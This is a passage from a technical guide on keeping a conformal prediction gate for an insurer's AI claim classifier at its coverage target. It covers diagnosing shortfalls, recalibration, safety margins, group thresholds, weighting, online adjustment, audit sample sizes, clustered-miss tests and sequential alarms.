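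Finally, the insurer should choose the window on the earlier part of the history and check it on the later part, because the best of many window lengths will look slightly better than it is, as with the best of many prompts. A single storm season can also determine the result, so the check should include at least one period when claims changed quickly.

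## Choose a repair that fits the cause

Once the insurer knows why its measured coverage is 91.3 percent, it can choose the repair that removes the cause with the least work. Several causes can be fixed without new labels, and if the measurement is at fault, the gate does not need to change.

| Diagnosed cause | Repair | New labels | Cost in set length and escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels or a skewed audit sample | Correct the measurement and leave the threshold alone | Second labels for some audited claims | None |
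| Bad luck in the calibration draw | Take a stricter rank | None | Slightly longer sets for all claims |
| Wrong rank in the code | Correct the code | None | More escalations, because the threshold rises |
| Model trained or tuned on the calibration claims | Recalibrate on clean claims | About 500 | More escalations |
| Changed model, prompt or settings | Restore the old version, or recompute the threshold from new scores for the old claims | None | None if restored, otherwise usually more escalations |
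| Changed mix of known groups | Group thresholds or weights | None if every group has enough old claims | More escalations, mainly in difficult groups |
| New kinds of claims, or new rules | Suspend automatic decisions on them and recalibrate | About 500, or at least 45 for a single group | All affected claims go to handlers until then |
| Continuing change | Rolling window or online adjustment | A steady supply | Sets that vary in length from week to week |

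### Recompute the threshold

If the system has changed but the claims have not, the insurer can recompute the threshold from data it already has. The replay gave every old calibration claim a new score, and the 476th smallest of these 500 scores is the new threshold. This works only if the new version was not trained on those claims. If the rules have changed but the kinds of claims have not, staff can relabel the old claims that the new rules affect and recompute the threshold from the corrected scores.

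If the claims themselves have changed, the insurer needs a fresh calibration set:

1. Freeze the model, prompt and settings.
2. Draw claims at random from current traffic, including those the system would process alone.
3. Label all of them, and leave out none because it is difficult.
4. Score them with the frozen system and take the score at the usual rank.
5. Keep the audit sample separate, so that it can still measure the result.

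*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* tested this repair on tissue images from five hospitals. For networks trained to detect tumours in images from three of the hospitals, the coverage of the prediction sets fell short of the target on images from the other two. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored coverage on average, across five networks and ten calibration samples for each. The images are small patches cut from 50 slides, so patches from the same slide were probably in both the calibration and the test data. Coverage on a new patient's slide could be lower.

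Fresh calibration restores coverage even if the model has become almost useless, but the prediction sets then grow. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* added increasing noise to images of handwritten digits, with an 80 percent coverage target. At the mildest of three reported noise levels, the old threshold covered 72 percent of images. Recalibrating on labelled noisy images restored 80 percent coverage, with an average of 0.8 digits per set. At the strongest level, the old threshold covered 24 percent. Recalibration again restored 80 percent coverage, but the average set contained 5.5 of the ten digits.

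An insurer whose sets grow like this needs a better model, and the fresh labels might do more good in training it.

### Add a safety margin

The ordinary rank gives 95 percent coverage on average over calibration draws. For the insurer's 500 claims, 47 percent of draws produce a threshold whose true coverage is below 95 percent. A stricter rank makes this less likely. Zwart calls the method the Small-Sample Beta Correction, and it uses the Beta distribution of true coverage:

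1. Choose the coverage wanted, here 95 percent, and the confidence, here 90 percent.
2. For each rank k, compute the probability that a draw from Beta(k, 501 − k) is at least 0.95.
3. Take the lowest rank for which this probability is at least 90 percent.

For the insurer, the rank is 482. At rank 481 the probability is about 87 percent, and at rank 482 it is about 91 percent. Average coverage rises from 95.0 to 96.2 percent (482/501). The insurer can apply this rank to its existing scores immediately.

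The method needs at least 45 calibration cases at this level and confidence. With fewer, even using the largest score as the threshold leaves more than a 10 percent chance of coverage below 95 percent.

The margin can also apply to the coverage a team will observe over a fixed number of future cases. Zwart simulated 500 calibration cases and 100 future cases, with a 90 percent target. Observed coverage was below target in 41.5 percent of runs with the ordinary rank, 451, and in 9.5 percent with the corrected rank, 467.

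On the Tox21 toxicity data, where Zwart calibrated each of the two labels separately, the correction reduced the share of runs with coverage below the 90 percent target from 30.5 to 6.8 percent. The share of molecules with a single-label set also fell, from 52 to 40 percent. In a workflow like the insurer's, a person would have to decide 12 more cases in every 100.

A safety margin protects only against an unlucky calibration sample. If the claims or the system have changed, the scores no longer follow the distribution assumed when calculating the margin, and the stated confidence no longer applies.

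### Give groups their own thresholds

A single threshold of 0.88 covered 98 percent of web claims and 80 percent of phone photos at calibration. With a threshold for each channel, each has its own guarantee, so a change in the mix cannot lower average coverage. The insurer can compute all three from its old calibration set:

| Channel | Calibration claims | Rank | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
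| Web form | 300 | 286 | 95.0% |
| Email | 150 | 144 | 95.4% |
| Phone photo | 50 | 49 | 96.1% |

The threshold for photos rises because it now has to cover 49 of the 50 old photos instead of 40, so fewer photo claims will have a single category. The threshold for web claims falls, which makes their sets smaller.

Each group needs at least 19 labels for a finite threshold and at least 45 for the safety margin described above. Even with 50 labels, the true coverage of the photo threshold has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points and about a 3 percent chance of being below 90 percent. If new photos are harder to read than old ones, the old photos can't correct for the change, and the insurer needs fresh labels for that channel.

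The groups can also be the correct categories. A new claim's correct category is unknown, so the gate compares each candidate category's score with that category's own threshold. Grouping this way matters when missing a rare category has serious consequences. The prediction sets in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions* covered ordinary moles, one of seven skin conditions, too often and the other six, including melanoma, too rarely.

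The number of labels needed grows quickly when groups overlap. Twelve categories in three channels make 36 combinations, which need 1,620 labels at 45 each. The time this takes will usually depend on how often the rarest combination occurs.

### Weight the old claims

Weighting keeps a single set of old scores but counts each one according to how common such claims are now. The weight of a claim with input x is

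w(x) = frequency of x among new claims / frequency of x among old claims.

In the insurer's audit, the shares of web, email and photo claims were 45, 30 and 25 percent, compared with 60, 30 and 10 percent at calibration. A web claim therefore has a weight of 0.75, an email 1 and a photo 2.5. The threshold is the smallest score q for which

(total weight of calibration claims scoring q or less) / (total weight of all calibration claims + weight of the new claim) ≥ 0.95.

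The 500 calibration claims have a total weight of 500. The 24 old misses together weigh 37.5, because ten of them are photos. For a new photo claim, the misses may weigh at most 22.6, so the threshold has to rise. If inputs do not fall into a few clear groups, a team can train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. When the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p).

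Weighting reduces the information in the calibration set, because a few heavily weighted claims determine the threshold. The usual measure is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). For the insurer, it is 396 instead of 500.

The threshold becomes infinite when the new claim's own weight exceeds 5 percent of the denominator. Suppose only 5 of the 500 calibration claims came from motorcycle owners, who now file 30 percent of claims. Each motorcycle claim then has a weight of 30, and 30/530 is 5.7 percent. Every new motorcycle claim would get a prediction set containing all twelve categories and would therefore go to a handler.

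This happened often in the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues. Under its soft shift, where old and new cases overlapped, the weighted method declined to give a finite interval for up to 76 percent of cases:

| Dataset | Effective sample size | Cases without a finite interval | Coverage of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht resistance | 7 | 76% | 90% |
| Building heating | 12 | 54% | 94% |
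| Concrete strength | 38 | 26% | 95% |
| The other four | 125 to 203 | 0–1% | 94–97% |

The method abstained because it had too few comparable calibration cases. Better estimates of the weights would not have reduced the abstentions. On the six datasets where the exact weights were known, it abstained on 28 percent of cases with exact weights and 26 percent with estimated ones. Weighting raised average coverage on these datasets from 91 to 95 percent, and coverage in the worst group from 83 to 92 percent, although the higher figures exclude the cases on which the method abstained.

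Under hard shift, abstention averaged 85 percent and reached 100 percent on three datasets. Abstaining is reasonable when the calibration data contain nothing similar, but the few remaining answers were not always safe. On the concrete data, the method answered about eight cases per run and covered 67 percent of them.

Weighting also fails when the right answer for a given input has changed. In the earlier example of wet ceilings, the affected photos are as common as before, so their weight is 1. The threshold therefore doesn't change, and coverage remains at 91 percent.

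### When nobody knows what has changed

Recent methods for unknown shift replace knowledge of the change with other assumptions. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, assume that a team can label a small random sample of the new cases. Their method keeps the old model:

1. Split the new labelled cases in two.
2. On the first half, train a small "audit model" to predict whether the old model's first choice is right.
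3. Use its predictions to correct the old model's probabilities.
4. Calibrate the corrected probabilities on the second half.

Predicting whether an answer is right is easier than relearning all the categories, so it may need fewer labels. The average coverage guarantee holds even if the audit model is poor, because the second half is an ordinary calibration set. A variant replaces steps 3 and 4 with a method that groups cases by predicted reliability and guarantees coverage in each group. Both guarantees apply only to the population that supplied the new labels, so if that population changes again, another sample is needed.

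*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction* uses no new labels. It assumes that each category is as common as before and that inputs within a category have shifted by a limited amount. Using the model's own first choices as labels would set the threshold too low, because the first choice always has the lowest score. The method therefore replaces some of these labels with random ones where the model is uncertain, which raises the threshold. It uses labelled old data to set the cutoff for uncertainty.

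Coverage missed the 80 percent target in both directions, at 53 percent on the noisiest digits and 93 percent on a 100-class image benchmark with mild noise. On that benchmark, the sets averaged 15.2 classes, while calibration with real labels reached 80 percent coverage with an average of 5.8. For the insurer, a stormy winter would break the assumption about category frequencies. I don't expect this method to replace fresh labels where a wrong decision is expensive.

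### Adjust the threshold after every label

Online adjustment suits claims that keep changing. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the permitted miss rate each time a label arrives:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, 0.05, and αₜ is the rate the gate uses for case t. The miss term is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The insurer would start with αₜ = 0.05 and set each claim's threshold to the calibration score at rank ⌈501 × (1 − αₜ)⌉. If αₜ is zero or less, the set contains every category.

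With γ = 0.01, a covered claim raises αₜ by 0.0005 and a miss lowers it by 0.0095, so 19 covered claims offset one miss, which is the ratio at 95 percent coverage. After one miss, αₜ is 0.0405 and the threshold moves from the 476th to the 481st score. After six misses in a row, αₜ is below zero and the threshold is infinite, so the next 18 claims all go to handlers before the threshold is finite again.

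The limit on misses follows from adding up the updates. After T claims,

αₜ = 0.05 + 0.01 × (0.05T − number of misses).

This value can't fall below −0.01, because a set with every category cannot miss. The number of misses is therefore at most 0.05T + 6. After 1,000 claims that is 56 misses, or 5.6 percent. In general,

average miss rate ≤ α + (α + γ)/(γT).

Fang states this version. Gibbs and Candès give a looser limit, 14.6 percent after 1,000 claims, because theirs also limits how far the miss rate can fall below the target. Both limits hold however the claims change.

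Over the first 300 claims, the tighter limit allows 21 misses, so the insurer's 26 could not have occurred in that period. The limit is much weaker for 300 claims later in the run, because a long easy period can raise αₜ to about 1. Fang's limit is then 116 misses.

A larger step reduces the excess but makes the gate less stable. With γ = 0.05, the limit is only two extra misses, but a single miss moves the threshold from the 476th score to the largest. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 and found that very small steps behaved much like a fixed miss rate. For scores that are distributed smoothly enough, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) extends the theory to short periods without requiring a team to know the size of the shift in advance.

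Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily share-price volatility with a 90 percent target. They published detailed results for four of twelve shares, which they chose because a fixed miss rate clearly failed on them. With online adjustment, coverage over 500-day windows stayed within the range expected by chance, including for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The method also did well on the other eight shares. Gao, Wang and Yu applied it to forecasts of quality scores for AI agents in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation*. The intervals widened by 35 percent after new releases, then narrowed again.

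### The risk behind each decision

Online adjustment controls the average of observed misses. The risk at a given moment is the probability that the current set will miss, and nobody observes it. If the next claim has a 40 percent risk and the gate happens to cover it, the rule records a hit and permits more misses, just as it would after a claim with no risk.

Fang proves that under arbitrary shift, no method can keep this risk below the target for every case unless its sets exclude nothing. The gate must choose its set before the label arrives. If a procedure would leave something out of the next set, the same history could be followed by a label that almost certainly lies outside that set. Because the history is the same, the procedure would still choose that set and almost certainly miss the label. Fang's proof concerns numerical intervals, but the argument also applies to the insurer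 whenever its gate leaves out a category.

Fang controls the average risk since the start by replacing the observed misses in the update with a larger number. This number is the sum of the misses, a margin from a confidence sequence to allow for chance, and a buffer for the misses that occur before the rule adjusts. With 95 percent confidence, the average risk then stays below the target at all times.

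The price is highest at the beginning. With a 5 percent target and the most efficient of Fang's three margins, the gate gives no finite interval for about the first 310 cases. Fang ran 500 simulations of 10,000 cases each, with abrupt changes after cases 4,000 and 7,000. All methods took their thresholds from the latest 1,000 scores:

| Method | Highest average risk, median run | Abstention, first 4,000 cases | Abstention afterwards | Interval width, first 4,000 cases |
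|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5% miss rate | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | 3.93 |
| Online adjustment | 5.9% | 0% | 2% | 3.94 |
| Online adjustment with Fang's correction | 3.9% | 16% | 3% | 4.21 |

The corrected method stayed below 5 percent in every run, while ordinary online adjustment exceeded 5 percent at some point in almost all runs. For the insurer, 16 percent of 4,000 claims would mean 640 extra claims for handlers.

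The same guarantee for a recent window requires far more abstention. With a fixed window of 500 cases, Fang's method abstained 96 percent of the time, so a team that wants a strict guarantee for its last 500 claims would be able to automate almost none of them. Fang therefore recommends guaranteeing the average since the start, or using windows that grow with the length of the run.

### Late and missing labels

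The limit of 56 misses assumes that each label arrives before the next claim. If labels arrive 100 claims late, the gate can make 100 further misses before the first miss affects the threshold. By the same argument, the limit then rises to 151 misses in 1,000 claims, or 15.1 percent. This is a worst case, but it shows that the guarantee is of little use to an insurer that waits months for labels.

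The order in which labels arrive also matters. In the earlier example of quick complaints, labels for 40 misses and 420 covered claims had arrived after two weeks. Together these change αₜ by 420 × 0.0005 − 40 × 0.0095, or −0.17, which is enough to send every claim to handlers even though coverage is exactly on target. Once the labels for all 950 covered claims and 50 misses have arrived, the changes add up to zero. The insurer can avoid the swing by waiting until a week's labels are complete before using any of them, but this makes the delay longer.

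The insurer should not count a claim as covered if its label never arrives. Suppose customers report 23 of every 40 misses and the software counts the unreported ones as covered. The rule keeps reported misses at 5 percent of claims, so the true miss rate settles at 5 × 40/23, or 8.7 percent. Actual coverage is then 91.3 percent, which matches the insurer's audit, while the rule's log records 95 percent.

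Skipping the unlabelled claims is safe only if the labelled ones are a random sample. If labels come mostly from escalated claims, the rule steers coverage of those claims to 95 percent but does not control it for the accepted ones. The insurer could instead label a random 5 percent of all claims and update only on those. The rule would then need 20,000 claims to make 1,000 updates, which is too slow to respond to a sudden change.

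### When to suspend automatic decisions

Some faults justify sending claims to handlers before anyone has measured the loss. The insurer should suspend automatic decisions on claims that fall under new rules, on kinds of claims missing from the calibration set, and on all claims after an unexplained change to the model. It should also suspend irreversible steps, such as payments, while a large gap remains unexplained.

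Otherwise, the decision to suspend the gate should depend on the error among accepted cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, sending all 700 accepted claims to handlers for €7,000 was cheaper than correcting the 45 errors for €9,000. If 30 of those errors are among 150 photo claims, suspending the gate only for photo claims costs €1,500 for handlers and €3,000 to correct the remaining 15 errors, or €4,500 in total. A partial suspension is often better, and it also puts less strain on the handlers.

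Lawal and colleagues argue that a workflow needs an explicit route for cases on which the system abstains, such as human review, a cautious default or a request for another measurement. Abstaining passes the decision to someone else without reducing the uncertainty. If handlers receive 700 more claims with no plan for dealing with them, the insurer may make fewer wrong decisions but more late ones.

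Suspension also speeds up the repair, because handlers now label every claim, including those the system would have accepted. The model can keep scoring claims without acting on them. At 1,000 claims a week, a fresh calibration set of 500 takes half a week to collect. Handlers should choose from all twelve categories rather than from the faulty gate's shortlist.

### Raising the nominal level instead

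Raising the nominal level to 97 or 98 percent until the dashboard shows 95 increases coverage, but it doesn't fix the cause and may make the gate much less useful.

Labelling errors are the clearest example. Earlier, a sound gate appeared to have 91.3 percent coverage because staff recorded 5 percent of covered claims as misses. With those errors, the dashboard can show 95 percent only if true coverage is 100 percent. To reach that, the insurer would have to include all twelve categories in nearly every set, and its automation would stop because of a fault in the audit.

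If photos cause the gap, raising the level for all claims lengthens the sets for web claims, which already had 98 percent coverage. Coverage for photos can remain well below 95 percent while the average looks right. If a faulty prompt causes the gap, the higher level will remain after someone corrects the prompt, and handlers will then receive claims the system could have processed. If the cause is continuing drift, coverage on the dashboard will fall below 95 percent again and someone will have to raise the level again.

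Adjusting the level until audit coverage reaches 95 percent also turns the audit sample into a calibration set. The audit then shows 95 percent coverage by construction, and the insurer has no independent measurement left. The safety margin keeps the audit independent because the insurer derives rank 482 only from a stated confidence and the size of the calibration set.

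## Verify the gate in the real workflow and keep watching it

Suppose the insurer has recalibrated its gate on 500 fresh claims with the safety margin described earlier. The threshold is now the 482nd smallest score, 0.91. The insurer should test the gate on live traffic before the system acts on any claim again.

### The acceptance test

1. Write down what counts as a pass. This includes the rate, the unit, the groups, the tolerated shortfall, the sample size and the largest acceptable number of misses. The insurer chooses coverage and counts each claim once, however often the system retries. It wants 95 percent and can't accept 92 percent or less. It sets a separate limit of 90 percent for phone photos.
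2. Freeze the gate and run it in shadow mode. The system scores every live claim and logs what it would have done, while handlers decide all the claims themselves.
3. Draw the audit sample at random from everything in the log, including claims the system would have processed alone.
4. Have staff label the sample without seeing the gate's prediction set or decision. Someone who sees "water damage" on the screen may simply agree with it. Claims that nobody can resolve stay in the sample and count as misses.
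5. Count the misses and apply the rule from step 1.

Factories have long accepted or rejected deliveries in this way. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, describes plans in which the sample size is fixed in advance and all items are collected before inspection starts. If the insurer looked at the first 200 labels and then decided whether to continue, the error rates calculated below would no longer apply.

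### How many claims to audit

The sample has to be large enough to distinguish an acceptable gate from an unacceptable one. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a formula for this. For a one-sided test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting the shortfall (the test's power), it is

N = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the miss rate on target and p₁ is the miss rate the test should detect. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.08, N is 383. The formula treats a whole-number count as if it were continuous, and NIST recommends adding 1/(p₁ − p₀), or 33 claims, to correct for this.

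| True coverage to detect | Claims needed | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 150 | 170 |
| 92% | 383 | 416 |
| 93% | 822 | 872 |
| 94% | 3,118 | 3,218 |

Detecting a coverage gap half as large takes a sample roughly four times the size. The insurer's original audit of 300 claims had only about a 70 percent chance of detecting a shortfall if true coverage was 92 percent.

With 416 claims, the gate passes if it has no more than 28 misses. By exact binomial calculation, a gate with 95 percent coverage has a 4.7 percent chance of failing, and a gate with 92 percent coverage has a 20 percent chance of passing. Reducing that 20 percent to 10 percent takes 555 claims before the correction. If wrongly passing a gate is the more serious error, the insurer can reverse the test and require evidence that coverage is above 92 percent, which takes about 440 claims for the same error rates.

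The safety margin also makes the acceptance test easier to pass. A gate calibrated at the ordinary 476th score has about a 10 percent chance of failing because of an unlucky calibration draw. At the 482nd score, the chance is under 2 percent.

Each group that needs its own decision needs its own sample. Testing twelve categories with 416 claims each takes 4,992 labels. If the insurer divides the 5 percent false-alarm rate by twelve, it needs about 750 claims per category, or 9,000 in total. Few teams can label that many, so they usually have to tolerate a larger shortfall in small groups. The formula gives a sample size of fewer than 100 claims for detecting 85 percent coverage in a category. However, NIST advises using the normal approximation only when the expected number of each outcome is at least five, which requires at least 100 claims at a 5 percent miss rate. With 100 claims per category,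 the insurer could fail any category with 13 or more misses and would detect 85 percent coverage about three times in four.

For phone photos, the insurer needs 170 claims and allows up to 13 misses. If its random sample contains only 104 such claims, it can draw 66 more at random and leave those 66 out of the overall figure.

### Predicting the next thousand claims

The labels from an acceptance test can also be used to forecast how many claims will go to handlers and how many mistakes will get past them. Zwart calls this design Calibrate-and-Audit. It uses one set of cases to set the threshold and a separate audit set to measure what the finished gate does.

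The second set is needed because the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the acceptance rate or the number of wrong automatic decisions. Once the threshold is fixed, each outcome in a fresh audit set is a yes or no with one unknown probability.

Zwart's table has a row for each possible prediction set and a column for each right answer. That suits a task with two answers, which is the only kind Zwart studies. With twelve categories, the insurer has to combine rows and columns. Its 416 claims might look like this:

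| Prediction set | Right category in the set | Storm damage was right but missing | Another category was right but missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only water damage | 72 | 7 | 1 | 80 |
| Only one other category | 182 | 1 | 7 | 190 |
| Several categories | 142 | 0 | 1 | 143 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 396 | 9 | 11 | 416 |

The gate passes with 20 misses, or 95.2 percent coverage. The system would have acted alone on 270 claims and been wrong on 16 of them, an error rate of 5.9 percent among accepted cases. It would have sent the other 146 claims to handlers.

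To forecast m future claims from n audited ones, the insurer multiplies each observed share p by m. The standard deviation of the forecast is approximately

√(m × p × (1 − p) × (1 + m/n)).

The 1 in the last bracket accounts for random variation in the future claims, and m/n for random variation in the audit. For the next 1,000 claims, the insurer should expect about 351 escalations, with a 95 percent range of roughly 295 to 405. At ten minutes per claim, a handler would need 49 to 68 hours to review them. The insurer should also expect about 38 wrong automatic decisions, with a range of about 20 to 65. This range comes from the Beta-binomial distribution, which Zwart uses and which suits small counts better than a symmetric range. A larger audit would narrow it, but even an unlimited audit would only reduce the standard deviation from 11 to 6.

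The table also shows a problem that the coverage test missed. At the earlier costs of €200 for a wrongly sorted claim and €10 for a handler's decision, automation saves money only when fewer than 5 percent of the automated decisions are wrong. When water damage is the only category in the set, 8 of 80 decisions, or 10 percent, are wrong. Running the gate as planned would have cost €4,660 for these 416 claims, compared with €4,160 for sending them all to handlers. Sending those 80 water-damage claims to handlers and leaving the rest of the gate unchanged would have reduced the cost to €3,860.

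The insurer found this rule by searching the audit table, so it should confirm the rule on new claims. With 8 errors in 80 cases, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate is about 4 to 19 percent, which includes the break-even rate.

If a team can't obtain a second set, Zwart suggests leaving out each calibration case in turn, recomputing the threshold, and recording what the gate would do with the omitted case. On one toxicity endpoint, this gave a range of 4.4 to 10.7 percent for non-toxic molecules wrongly labelled toxic, and a separate audit gave 5.2 to 9.0 percent. Zwart recommends the shortcut for planning but not for certification. Both methods assume that future cases resemble the audited ones, so a forecast made in summer may not hold in the storm season.

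### Comparing the gate with random escalation

Any gate that sends claims to people reduces the number of wrong automatic decisions, even if it picks the claims at random. A useful gate has to reduce that number more than random selection of the same share of claims would.

Gurram (2026) makes this comparison in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, for agents that answer requests by calling tools such as calendars and weather services. A rule-based monitor made the agent abstain after a second tool error, or when its answer contained a number that no tool had returned. Without the monitor, GPT-4o-mini gave wrong answers on 55.8 percent of 600 tasks. With it, wrong answers fell to 32.8 percent of all tasks, and the agent abstained on 33.5 percent.

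Abstaining at random on the same share of tasks would have left 37.1 percent wrong (55.8 × 0.665), so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing the right tasks. Without the monitor, the agent had answered 85 percent of the 139 tasks stopped by the tool-error rule wrongly. It had answered only 24 percent of the 62 tasks stopped by the number rule wrongly, so that rule did worse than picking at random, partly because it reacted to list numbering and parts of dates.

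Those figures rely on a crude score based on words shared with a reference text. When Gurram checked the answers against the tools' actual output, the advantage disappeared. The monitor had abstained on 186 of the 475 tasks that could be checked this way. The agent without the monitor had answered 100 of those 186 wrongly, compared with the 130 expected if the monitor had abstained at random. Some of this difference is noise, because the two sets of answers came from separate runs, and identical runs disagreed on about 15 percent of labels.

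Shadow mode avoids that noise because the insurer can compare the gate's decision with the label on the same output. Suppose the model's first choice was wrong for 46 of the 416 audited claims, and the gate would have escalated 30 of these and let the other 16 through. Escalating 146 claims at random would have caught only about 16 of the 46 errors. The gate would have caught about 14 more, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

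A gate's good result on one task is weak evidence that it will work on another. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?* tested whether two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported low confidence on the decisions that needed review. Across 2,004 decisions from four benchmarks, confidence was informative for structured questions but of little use for software engineering. The study is small, so it is better evidence that the tasks differ than of how much they differ.

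### Testing the handlers too

Gurram's calculation counts every abstention as "not wrong". That is reasonable for measuring how well a monitor selects tasks, but in the insurer's workflow a person still has to decide the escalated claims and can make mistakes.

If handlers get 5 percent of the 146 escalated claims wrong, about 23 of the 416 claims end up in the wrong category, including the 16 wrong automatic decisions. If they get 15 percent wrong, the total is about 38. The handlers' usual error rate is a poor guide because the gate leaves them with the difficult claims.

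Shadow mode can't measure this, because handlers work without the gate's shortlists. After the gate passes, the insurer should run a limited trial in which a random half of the escalated claims arrive with a shortlist. Staff who don't know which claims had one then check the decisions. Detecting a rise in handler errors from 4 to 8 percent takes about 435 claims in each group. The insurer should also record how long each decision takes and how many claims wait overnight.

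In the audit, only one of the 143 lists with several categories lacked the right one, so routine work provides too few examples to tell whether handlers notice when it is missing. To test this, the insurer can remove the right category from, say, 50 lists in a practice exercise and count how often handlers look beyond the list.

### Too many misses, or misses in clusters

Once the gate is live, the insurer needs to know whether misses become more frequent and whether they occur close together. Banks have long had the same problem with forecasts of trading losses. They set a limit that losses should exceed on, for example, 1 percent of days, and then compare it with actual losses. The finance literature calls a day when losses exceed the limit an "exception" or a "hit", which corresponds to a miss here.

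Suppose the insurer audits 60 claims in the order they arrived. The first 30 are covered, the next 3 are misses, and the last 27 are covered.

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, introduced a test of the overall miss rate. With k misses among n claims, observed rate p̂ = k/n and target rate p, the statistic is

2 × [k × ln(p̂/p) + (n − k) × ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))].

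A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. Here p̂ is exactly 5 percent, so the statistic is zero. For the original audit, with 26 misses in 300 claims, it is 7.0. Like the plain binomial test, this test doesn't account for random variation in the calibration sample.

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, provided the test for clusters. It compares the miss rate after a covered claim with the miss rate after a miss. The 60 claims contain 59 neighbouring pairs:

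| Previous claim | Next claim covered | Next claim missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 55 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Missed | 1 | 2 | 66.7% |

The log-likelihood of the pairs is −6.93 under these two rates and −11.86 under a single rate of 3/59. The statistic is twice the difference, or 9.87, well above the cutoff of 3.84. The total number of misses is fine, but their order suggests a common cause, such as a storm or a faulty form. A joint test of the number and order of misses adds the two statistics and uses a cutoff of 5.99.

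These cutoffs are approximations for long sequences. For short ones, *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (Pajhede, 2015) recommends simulating the statistic for a gate with no fault. This case is simple enough that the insurer can count the arrangements instead. Three misses can fall among 60 claims in 34,220 ways, and all three are adjacent in 58 of them, which gives a probability of 0.17 percent.

Christoffersen's test can easily fail to detect clustered misses because it only compares neighbouring claims. If the misses are claims 30, 32 and 34, no miss directly follows another, and the statistic falls to 0.32. Pajhede's extension instead checks for any miss among the previous k claims. With k = 5, the miss rate is 2 in 9 after a recent miss and 1 in 46 otherwise, and the statistic is 4.1.

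Aich and colleagues found the same weakness with real forecasts. They tested one-sided forecasts of large losses on thirteen financial series. Kupiec's test and the joint test detected no faults in any series, but a broader test that used the previous four outcomes and the current forecast detected faults in eleven. Lopez's *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* (1999) reports that standard tests often failed to detect faulty forecasts in simulations of 500 days.

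The insurer also has trouble detecting short clusters of misses because it audits only a small random share of its claims. If it audits 5 percent and a faulty form spoils ten claims in a row, the sample will probably contain at most one of them. To detect such clusters, it has to audit some runs of consecutive claims as well, or group misses by broker and form as described earlier.

Lopez also describes how US regulators turned such counts into a rule fixed in advance. A bank with up to four exceptions in 250 trading days was in the green zone. With five to nine, it moved to the yellow zone and its capital requirement increased in steps. With ten or more, it was in the red zone and also had to improve its risk system. The insurer could use similar zones for each regular audit of 416 claims. It would take no action for up to 28 misses, investigate for 29 to 35, and suspend automatic decisions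 for 36 or more (coverage of 91.3 percent or less). A gate whose coverage is exactly nominal would have 36 or more misses less than once in 800 audits.

### Alarms that run all the time

A quarterly audit can leave a fault undetected for three months. A sequential alarm checks the gate after every new label, using limits that remain valid however often someone looks. Zhang and colleagues built such an alarm from the prediction-powered estimates described earlier:

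1. Before deployment, estimate the error rate from labelled cases, take an upper confidence limit, and add the largest tolerable increase. The result is the alarm level.
2. At each step, collect one case with a human label and fifteen without, and combine them into a prediction-powered estimate, with a second model as the judge.
3. Average the estimates since the start and subtract a margin that is valid at all times.
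4. Raise an alarm when the result exceeds the alarm level.

The guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It doesn't say how quickly a real one will come.

| Test | True average error crosses the limit | Alarm with human labels only | Prediction-powered alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model answering questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |
| Image classifier with growing noise | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |

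In the language-model test, the false alarm rate stayed below the 15 percent target. In the image test, an alarm that used no human labels never went off. The timing of the alarm also depended on the quality of the second model, which supplied the labels. The alarm went off at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at about step 509 with a small Qwen model.

The saving over human labels alone is modest, and the remaining delay is long. An insurer that labels 25 claims a week would need almost nine weeks to collect the 220 human labels between step 280 and step 500. Zhang and colleagues also tested a severe change, switching to questions the model couldn't answer. A fall in coverage of three or four points would probably take longer to detect.

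Part of the delay comes from averaging over all audited claims since the start. Suppose the insurer tolerates an average miss rate of 6 percent, and the rate jumps from 5 to 9 percent after 1,000 audited claims. Even if the insurer knew the true rates, the average would not exceed 6 percent until 334 audited claims later. If the jump came after only 100 audited claims, it would take 34. The insurer can react faster by restarting the average each month, but it then has to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the restarts, as with repeated audits, which makes each alarm slower.

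### When to audit again

Some changes justify a new audit before any alarm goes off:

| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new model version, prompt, temperature, category list, answer parser or search component | Replay the calibration claims, then audit the new version in shadow mode |
| A new threshold or window length | Audit again, and show the dates before and after the change separately |
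| New claims rules or labelling instructions | Suspend automatic decisions on the affected claims, recalibrate on new labels, then audit those claims |
| A new channel, product or large broker | Audit that group separately |
| An unusual acceptance rate or mix of predicted categories | Look for a change in the claims or the system, and label a random sample |
| An alarm, or 29 or more misses | Recheck the labels and the sampling first, then draw new claims |
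| A new screen, workload or team for the handlers | Repeat the handler trial |
| No known change for three months | Run the regular audit anyway |

The last row is necessary because a change in which category is right can leave every input and score as it was.

### A record that another team can check

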